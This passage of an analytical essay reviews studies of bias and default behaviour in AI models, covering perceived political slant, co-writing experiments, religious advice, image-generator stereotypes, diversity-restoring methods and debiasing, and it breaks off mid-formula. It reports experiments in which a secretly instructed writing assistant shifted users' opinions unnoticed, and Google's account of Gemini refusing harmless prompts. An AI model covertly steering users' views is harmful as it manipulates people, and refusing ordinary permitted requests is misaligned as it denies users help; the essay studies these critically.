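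The reply also assumes that the person who can change the default is the one it affects. That is true of a voice or a writing style, but only partly true of a dinner suggestion with meat, where the main objection concerns the animal, or of a hiring picture that affects applicants who never used the generator. Giving users more control protects their own preferences, but everyone else affected still depends on what those users happen to ask for.

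## What users take to be neutral

A user can change a default only after noticing it. People often notice a slant in political answers because they can compare the answers with their own views. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how slanted such answers look to Americans. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 contested topics, including the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. A sample of 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they made 180,126 judgements.

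Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which were seen as close to neutral. Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased output, came second. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a second round with models available by late summer 2025, in which xAI's Grok was the most left-leaning.

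The agreement between the parties is the most informative part of the result, because if people simply saw their own position as the centre, Democrats should have found left-leaning answers neutral. However, the topics are mostly about values, so the study provides little evidence of how people judge answers to factual questions.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Their answers then contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". People saw less slant in these answers, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. On the death penalty, an Alibaba model had produced an answer in favor of abolition that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that American states disagree.

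In the second round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers had judged unslanted. This conflicts with research that Fisher and colleagues cite, in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. But the ratings don't prove that removing a slant makes an answer better, because a reader who dislikes an answer for some other reason may also call it slanted.

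### Slant that readers see and slant they miss

Readers judge slant against their own expectations, while auditors measure skew against a reference they chose, so an answer can rate high on one and low on the other. Readers may see a slant in an answer that reports the evidence accurately. Hall suspects that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" could seem biased, and plans to test this. Perceived slant also varies by country. Conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept publicly funded healthcare, so an answer that favours it may look moderate to a reader in London and left-wing to one in Houston.

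An answer can also favour one side without looking slanted. Suppose a model always lists both parties' arguments but recommends the same party's policy every time. Adding the words "complex" and "careful" might make its answers seem more neutral without changing the recommendations.

A test by the *Washington Post* in mid-2026 shows how much measured political skew can depend on the method. The newspaper asked six models political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words and requesting language suited to a ninth-grader. It then counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most skewed, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,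 reran the test on two of the models, got similar results under the original instructions, and then relaxed the conditions one at a time.

| Conditions | Left-leaning arguments only, GPT-5.5 | Left-leaning arguments only, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
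| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Some of this is unsurprising, since 30 words leave little room to present a second side. Another instruction was "Do not give the essay a title", and the word "essay" may have prompted the models to argue a case, though the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

The last row changes the set of questions instead of the instructions, keeping only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removes a question about conquering new territory for resources, which the *Post* had treated as dividing left from right. The cut is reasonable, but anyone measuring balance has to decide which disagreements deserve it.

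Giving both sides is also a lenient standard. Under stricter scoring of the same reduced set of questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. AI models did the scoring, with some checks by hand. Hall and his co-authors found that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, so these figures don't measure how many readers would have noticed the preference.

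### Suggestions that move the writer

People are worse at noticing a slant when the AI is helping them write. In an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans each wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue for social media with one group and against it with the other.

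People were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good if they had the favourable assistant, or bad if they had the critical one. The effect on the posts was moderate (d = 0.5). It was larger among people who finished quickly, which suggests that some accepted suggestions for convenience, but it persisted among those who took four to six minutes (d = 0.34). Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

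The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The shifts in opinion were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one).

Most participants didn't notice the slant, although 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. Only 10% of people who shared the assistant's view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced.

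Jakesch and colleagues couldn't establish how the assistant changed people's minds. If its arguments had gradually persuaded people, their posts should have drifted towards its side, but the posts differed from the first sentence onward. Another possible explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people with no firm view partly infer their opinion from what they do. Someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that they like it.

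The experiment covered only one topic, and it measured opinions soon after the writing, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Its assistant was also probably far more one-sided than an ordinary product, so the experiment is better evidence of what a biased assistant could do than of what current assistants are doing.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up, used two experiments with 2,582 people to test other topics and whether warnings help. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news'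 *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent their opinions from shifting. Biased suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers attribute this to users in effect writing the biased views themselves. That explanation is probably incomplete, because Particle.news reports that opinions shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Reading a suggestion while writing may be enough to change an opinion.

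Stating a default assumption works well when a user can check and correct it, as with the passport an itinerary assumes. The result on warnings suggests that it works less well for opinions, because a person who knows that the assistant leans one way still has no simple way to correct for its influence.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

The assistants in those experiments were deliberately biased, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, kept the model's defaults. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country, and randomly assigned about half of them to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity, and a festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

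The model's most common suggestions for the first and third topics included pizza, sushi and Christmas. Before the experiment, the researchers had tried adding "Give American suggestions" to its instructions, which made no noticeable difference because the suggestions were already Western. With or without this instruction, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the writer's words gave an Indian context. An Indian writer who typed "My favourite food is" and paused was therefore likely to see pizza, but would probably have got suitable help if they had mentioned *biryani* first.

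Agarwal and colleagues found that the assistant's suggestions drew Indian participants towards Western writing styles. The suggestions affected which foods or festivals participants chose, and also led them to describe their own food and festivals with less cultural detail, more as an outsider might. Essays by people from the same country also became more alike.

Indians used the assistant more than Americans did. It supplied 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% for Americans, and they accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, compared with 19%. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Using the assistant more may have exposed Indian writers to more of the Western default, though they could also have used it more because suggestions appeal to people writing in a second language.

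The paper's claim that Americans gained more from the assistant is weaker. Writing time fell by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and the difference wasn't significant. Americans gained more only in writing speed per accepted suggestion, a measure that tends to fall as people accept more suggestions.

The researchers also report that Indians edited suggestions in significantly more tasks, 63.5% compared with 59.4%. Their test treated 100 random resamples of the same data as independent observations, which greatly exaggerates the certainty. The spread they report across the resamples implies a standard error of about six points for the difference, so a four-point gap could easily be chance.

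### Half of a comparison

Even an attentive user can't see some slants, because seeing them takes a second conversation that the user never has. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that the user had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another, then asked for the models' thoughts. They tried every pair of 14 religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism, in both directions, which gave 182 prompts and 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

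For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average rating for leaving it from the average for joining it. Suppose a model's answers average 5 when users want to join a religion and 3.5 when they want to leave it. The difference is 1.5 in the religion's favour. A model that encouraged or discouraged every change equally would score 0, so the test doesn't require a view on whether changing religion is a good idea.

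Every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave the faith were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower. The models also disagreed with one another. Buddhism came out near neutral overall because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and others disfavoured it.

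A single answer often looks like ordinary careful advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that "Many people romanticize Buddhism" and recommended honest self-examination. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í Faith that the change would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Either might be good advice, but a user who saw only one answer couldn't tell whether the model gives the same advice to everyone.

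Israelsen and colleagues don't call the differences bias, because religions differ in how much they demand of members and how readily they accept converts. A warning about the social consequences of leaving a strict group may be accurate, while the same warning about a looser one would be misleading. But differences between religions don't easily explain why models disagree about Buddhism. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. Six human raters agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on a sample of 28 answers, except on those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the humans or GPT-5.4 rated Gemini's answers as more encouraging.

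A companion study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), gave 27 models 150 questions that don't mention religion, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" On average, the models referred to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader in about 8% of their answers. In a survey, 1,125 Americans rated whether they expected an answer to refer to religion, and the average was around 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "maybe".

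The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between people and models, which guaranteed a wide gap. The survey also asked what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", which may differ from what they want from a chatbot. One of the 150 questions was "How old is the universe?", and an answer of 13.8 billion years counted as an omission. The paper also scores one answer as having no religious content, although that answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

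Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion for abstract questions about death or truth but neglect it in practical matters such as grief. However, their own results list grief among the themes where models mentioned religion more often. Their better-supported finding is that people's expectations and the models' behaviour were only weakly correlated across all 343 questions (r = 0.26). Models therefore seem poor at predicting when people expect religion to come up, and a reader who isn't expecting it has no reason to notice its absence.

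### Can a system be politically neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible for reasons besides the lack of a neutral point between left and right. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Models also absorb views from training data and human raters, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer to a particular person.

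Their alternative is to approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways of doing so.

| Method | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may lose information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Stating the current level of spending can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
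| Output transparency | A label marks a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets much the same answer | It ignores what individual users want |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their leanings | It can reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's overall leanings | The leanings remain |
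| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users may get conflicting answers, or use only one system |

Labels look less promising if warnings don't stop opinions from shifting, as the experiments on writing suggest. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that biased models can influence people who know about the bias. Diversity requires systems that differ, but most of the models in Hall's surveys leaned the same way. Specialised chatbots could add some variety. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes one built on Shia Islamic sources. Its founder says general chatbots often lack the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately, but its developers still have to choose which scholars it relies on.

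Fisher and colleagues also tested which methods four models from 2024 and early 2025 used. On contested political questions, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. Balance can also be a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was right. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o classified the answers and its labels matched those of human annotators only 75% of the time.

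The opposing view is that a system can be even-handed without finding a neutral point, as long as it treats matching requests from opposite sides alike. If a model writes a strong essay for one party's tax policy, it should write an equally strong one for the other's. Auditors can check this without deciding which policy is right or where the centre lies. Israelsen and colleagues tested advice on religion this way. Fisher and colleagues partly concede the point, allowing that narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them, such as tolerance.

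This avoids the problem of the missing midpoint, but someone still has to decide which requests match. A question about conquering territory can be worded for or against, though few people in either party want conquest. Equal treatment can also misrepresent the evidence. In February 2024, Gemini wouldn't say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and left it to each individual to decide. The essay test also wouldn't detect something that both essays leave out. I think even-handedness is still a usable standard for disputes about values between large, identifiable groups, but much less useful where the facts are settled or where nobody has listed the sides.

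### How companies score themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test, from October, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checks for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying a user's charged language, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses had nothing to do with politics, so the figure could be this low even if ChatGPT had a strong political slant.

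Anthropic's test, from November, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political positions. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality. The test also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. Anthropic released the test for others to use and reported the same three measures in the system card for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5.

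Grok scored high on Anthropic's test even though Hall's respondents had rated a Grok model the most left-leaning only a few months earlier. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's test measures whether a model serves each side equally well when the user has taken a side, while Hall's survey measures how politically slanted answers seem when the user hasn't. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left by default.

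Hall calls the companies' tests serious and thoughtful but objects that both rely on the companies' own models as judges. A model may not detect a bias it shares, and the public has little reason to trust a company that grades itself. He would use panels of ordinary people instead, though large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly. Panels can also reward an answer for sounding neutral when the evidence clearly favours one side. Hall accepts that facts and principles should sometimes outweigh perceived slant.

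### A federal requirement

In the United States, neutrality is also a condition of selling language models to the federal government. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. One is truth-seeking, which covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and admitting uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a company that breaks them may have to pay for its model's removal.

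The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The order was still part of the political argument after the *Washington Post*'s test that summer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* warns that inflated figures could help the president pressure companies into skewing answers in his favour.

The Fairness Doctrine is an American precedent for mandating balance. From 1949, it required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it led stations to avoid controversy altogether, and the government repealed it in 1987. AI companies could respond to the order similarly, by making their models refuse or avoid political questions.

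The order also gives companies the option of disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. But disclosure works best for judgements that a developer made deliberately and wrote down, and the ban on partisan judgements applies only to intentional ones. It is much harder to disclose or prohibit a slant that emerged from training without anyone choosing it, as GPT-4o's preference for pizza and Christmas probably did.

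## Changing a default through prompts, steering and retraining

A user can often override a default by saying what they want, for example by typing "baseball bat" instead of "bat". This works less well when the request goes against a stereotype. The image generator Qwen-Image draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation". *IMPLICIT-Bench* reports that the model still drew a man in every sampled image when asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

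Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 1,831 scenes with three prompts each. In one scene, the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field." The stereotype prompt makes the sprinter Black, and the anti-stereotype prompt makes the sprinter white. The researchers generated three images from each prompt and had an AI model judge which of the two attributes each image showed, if either.

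With neutral prompts, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. A second judge, which answered "neither" more often, put the shares at 37% and 3.5%. The researchers began with 4,705 scenes and kept only those whose neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, so these figures don't describe ordinary requests. In new images, 61% of a sample of the kept scenes still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9% of a sample of the rejected ones.

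The researchers then grouped the scenes by how many of the three neutral images showed the stereotype.

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Success of requests for the stereotype | Success of requests for its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 81% | about 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |
| All scenes | 72% | 48% |

Requests for the opposite of the stereotype succeeded no less often where the default was stronger, but their failures were more likely to show the stereotype. It appeared in 31% of the images for these requests where all three neutral images showed it, compared with 3% where none did. In the latter case, most failures showed neither the stereotype nor its opposite.

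The grouping shows a correlation, and part of the 97% may reflect attributes that are easy to draw. Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers had not used to select the scenes, showed an even larger gap of 59 percentage points where its own default was strongest. Both are open models. The researchers gave two newer commercial systems only the neutral prompts, so the study can't show whether those systems would draw the woman mover.

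### Telling the system which stereotype to avoid

A product can also try to correct a default through prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewords the user's request before an image is generated. On its own, the rewriter in the study turned the mover prompt into one about "a professional mover" in work clothes, which didn't address gender. When the researchers specified that the stereotypical mover was a man, it produced "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender."

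Embedding steering leaves the words alone and shifts their encoding. If e is the encoding of the neutral prompt, the generator uses

e + α × (encoding of the anti-stereotype text − encoding of the stereotype text)

If the two texts are "a woman mover" and "a man mover", the subtraction largely cancels what they share and leaves an approximate direction from man to woman. The number α sets how far to move in that direction, and the main tests set it to 2. White and Cotterell's edit of "bat" was similar, but it also removed part of the original encoding.

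An edit can reduce a stereotype by ruining the picture, so the researchers combined two judgements in one score. An image that no longer shows the requested scene gets 0. Any other image gets 1 − b/5, where b is its stereotype rating from 0 to 5. The final score is the average of these values times 100. The table covers rewriting and the steering method with the largest gain.

| Method | Knowledge of the stereotype | Average stereotype rating | Images that fit the prompt | Combined score |
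|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting | None | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting | Looked up | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewriting | Supplied | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering | Looked up | 2.58 | 65.7% | 27.9 |
| Steering | Supplied | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |

When the researchers supplied the relevant stereotype, the best method gained 9.5 points. When the system had to look it up in the benchmark's collection, the largest gain was 2.9 points, because the search found the right entry only 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the right entry from the collection, no method beat the uncorrected generator. For an army commander, for example, the search returned a contrast between smart and scruffy clothes instead of the relevant one between intimidating and kind. A real user's prompt may also have no matching entry, so the gain in practice could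 be smaller than 2.9 points.

The gains also depend on which model scores the images. Qwen3-VL scored them and had also written the new prompts. The researchers had another model, InternVL3, rate images from 297 scenes after four kinds of correction. Its ratings also showed less stereotyping, but none of the four corrections significantly improved the combined score. InternVL3's ratings matched human ratings less closely than Qwen3-VL's did, so they aren't clearly more reliable, but the improvement is less certain than the table suggests.

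Another weakness is that the score has no target mix. It rises as images show less of the stereotype, so a corrected system that drew every mover as a woman would score higher than one that drew equal numbers of men and women.

Steering looks more promising when developers know in advance which attribute to correct. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) generated 100 images per profession with FLUX and reports more varied genders and races for jobs such as firefighter and carpenter. *FairImagen* (2025), which also edits encodings, found that developers had to balance fairness against keeping the picture faithful to the prompt. Both projects chose gender and race beforehand and tested job titles, so neither had to work out which attribute was relevant to a prompt, such as kindness for an army commander.

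### A range of people where the prompt ruled it out

A correction can also wrongly change a detail that the request had already settled. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had been sharing historically inaccurate images, including some of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become too cautious over time and started refusing harmless prompts. According to Raghavan,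 the two problems together produced images that were "embarrassing and wrong".

His examples show three kinds of prompt that the correction needed to distinguish. "Someone walking a dog" leaves ethnicity open, while "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it. A prompt about a particular army in a particular year doesn't mention ethnicity, but the history largely determines it. A rule that adds variety whenever the prompt names no ethnicity handles the first two correctly but gets the soldiers wrong.

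Google didn't specify in its account whether "tuned" meant retraining the model, rewriting users' prompts or both, so it is unclear which method failed. The case does illustrate the problem with applying one target everywhere. Showing a varied set of people suits most users who ask for dog walkers, but it misinforms users who ask for Nazi-era soldiers.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can sometimes recover variety in a text model's answers by changing the form of the request. In verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, a prompt such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" becomes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The user can then choose among the answers, or a program can draw one at random.

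The method relies on a tuned model's tendency to give the most typical response to any prompt. A request for one joke tends to produce one particular joke, but when the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set.

In one test, stories had to begin with "Without a goodbye". In the three published examples from ordinary prompting, a woman called Elara vanishes from bed, and a man called Liam searches for her or stares at what she left behind. With verbalized sampling, the stories are about a friend's email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

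Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as ordinary prompting did. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed about the same as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% when the prompt asked only for a list and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. A user who just wants options can therefore start by asking for a list.

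Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tulu 3, through its training. After preference tuning, ordinary prompting produced poems with 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. The basic version somewhat lowered writing quality, mostly in smaller models. Users can ask for less common answers by setting a limit, such as a probability below 10% for each answer.

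The method recovers roughly the mix in the training text. When asked for American states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text, while ordinary prompting kept returning a few states such as California and Texas. The training mix is a reasonable target for story ideas, but using it for descriptions of nurses reproduces whatever skew the text had.

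Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, offer some further support for asking a model for a whole distribution. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right shares. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for single answers and 0.03 for descriptions. Warning the model about its bias made no difference.

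Describing those targets was easy, however, because the prompt had already stated them. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, and the model itself had to supply the share of people giving each answer. Its average distance from the real results was 0.22 when it was asked directly for the national distribution and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. Even with the direct request, more than a fifth of the predicted answers were in the wrong category on average.

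Another way to get variety is to have the model generate its own randomness. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* tells a model to write a random string and then derive its answer from it. For a coin flip, the model could add up the characters' numeric codes and check whether the total is odd. Even if each code has a 70% chance of being odd, the sum of ten independent codes is odd almost exactly half the time. A model's characters aren't fully independent, so the result depends on how much its strings vary.

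Sakana AI reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to real random sampling this way. Jang and colleagues had little success when they made GPT-4o follow a sampling procedure step by step, because the model also skewed the single random number that the procedure started from. A developer who can run a program can have it draw the random number instead of using either method.

### Ban Elara and get Hemlock

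When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", it answered 37 in 52% of calls. This is displacement, in which a new default replaces the suppressed one.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde tested for displacement in stories. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and compared ways of reducing repeated names. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. In another method, they gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them.

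The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. It separates names that were already common in a model's ordinary stories (at least 2% of its characters) from all others. The averages leave out Llama 3.3, which rarely named its characters.

| Method | Match on a common name | Match on another name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
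| List of banned names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| AI reviewer that rejects overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Running tally | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

After the ban, one version of Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times, and another used "Fitzwilliam" more than any other name. The total still fell by more than three-quarters, so the study's conclusion that such lists don't remove the repetition is too strong. A more serious problem is that the names became less realistic. The share of characters whose first name appears in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Under the ban, Llama 3.3 named many more characters, including 78 called Zorvath, and its rate of matches rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

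The running tally worked best. The model first writes a story with placeholders such as "[CHAR_1]" instead of names. It then proposes five sets of names, each with a probability, as in verbalized sampling. A separate program checks how common each name was in the model's earlier output and how common it has become in the current batch. For example, if the most probable set includes an Elara, and Elara already accounts for 6% of characters, the program rejects that set and takes the most probable one in which every name is below 2%. It then fills in the placeholders and updates the tally.

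This cut the average rate of matches by 95%. Most of the improvement came from placeholders and verbalized sampling, which cut the rate by 89% without the tally. But without a record of earlier stories, a model could still overuse the same names, though less than before. One Qwen model gave the name Elara to between 9% and 12% of its characters throughout a run of 209 stories. With the tally, Elara soon stopped being the most common name.

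The 0.4% rate also depends on what counts as a match. The program compares first names when it chooses, but Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different names in the published rate. If only first names are compared, the rate is 1.0%, only slightly below the AI reviewer's 1.1%. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally. It repeats names less than human fiction does. In English, 44% of characters still had real names.

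Three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared some of the stories without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the tally's names to the uncorrected ones in six of the eight comparisons that had a winner, a result that could easily be due to chance. The tally also has little effect on plots. In a related test without the picture prompts used for the main stories, the stories grew more alike regardless of the characters' names.

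### Changing the model itself

Retraining can change a default so that users don't have to correct it in every prompt. One way to do this is to rebalance the training data. Developers can add altered copies of existing examples, such as "the nurse took off his coat" beside "the nurse took off her coat", or select examples so that groups appear more evenly.

A small imbalance left after rebalancing can still grow during later tuning. Under the formula for typicality bias, tuning raises the odds between two equally good answers to some power. A 50/50 split stays the same, but a 52/48 split becomes about 63/37 if the power is 6.7, as in the strongest of the earlier examples. That power is illustrative, but the possible growth is a reason to measure a default again after the last stage of training.

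A more direct method is to fine-tune the model on examples from the population it should resemble. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, tested this on four small models using answers to three large opinion surveys. For each question and demographic group, it divided the chance that two of the model's answers would match by the chance that two real respondents' answers would. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do. A higher ratio means they vary too little, and a lower one means they vary too much.

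Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to that level, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before further examples brought it down.

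When the models wrote computer programs, the two Gemma models' solutions varied less than human-written programs, and the two Qwen models' solutions varied more. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four models closer to the human level of variation.

A model can have a ratio of 1 without giving the right answers at the right rates. If 80% of people answer yes and 20% answer no, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If a model instead answers no 80% of the time, two of its answers also agree 68% of the time. Someone also has to choose the population and collect its answers, which is much harder for stories than for a survey.

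Developers can also adjust a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, without retraining the model. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for prompts like "Surprise me" but not for prompts like "Be precise", then made those weights larger. They tested this on six open models. In ratings by 720 people, the altered models' ideas were about 0.4 standard deviations more original and surprising than those of the unaltered models, and the altered models repeated themselves less. Their suggested uses for everyday objects also became less useful. For example, one suggestion was to turn a book into a giant marimba. Shifting the model's internal signals instead of its weights worked about as well on a word test, but the benefit didn't carry over to the more open tasks.

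Undoing part of the original tuning restores variety, but it has a similar drawback because it also undoes some of the training that taught the model to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, then added different proportions of the difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the requested distributions was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it.

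### Passing the test that the fix was built for

A correction can succeed on one measure while leaving the association in place. Researchers found this out with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that Bailey and colleagues used to compare words for people. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far it lies along the direction from "she" to "he". They then removed that component from words such as "nurse" that aren't gendered by definition. If w is the word's embedding and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

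w − (w · g) g

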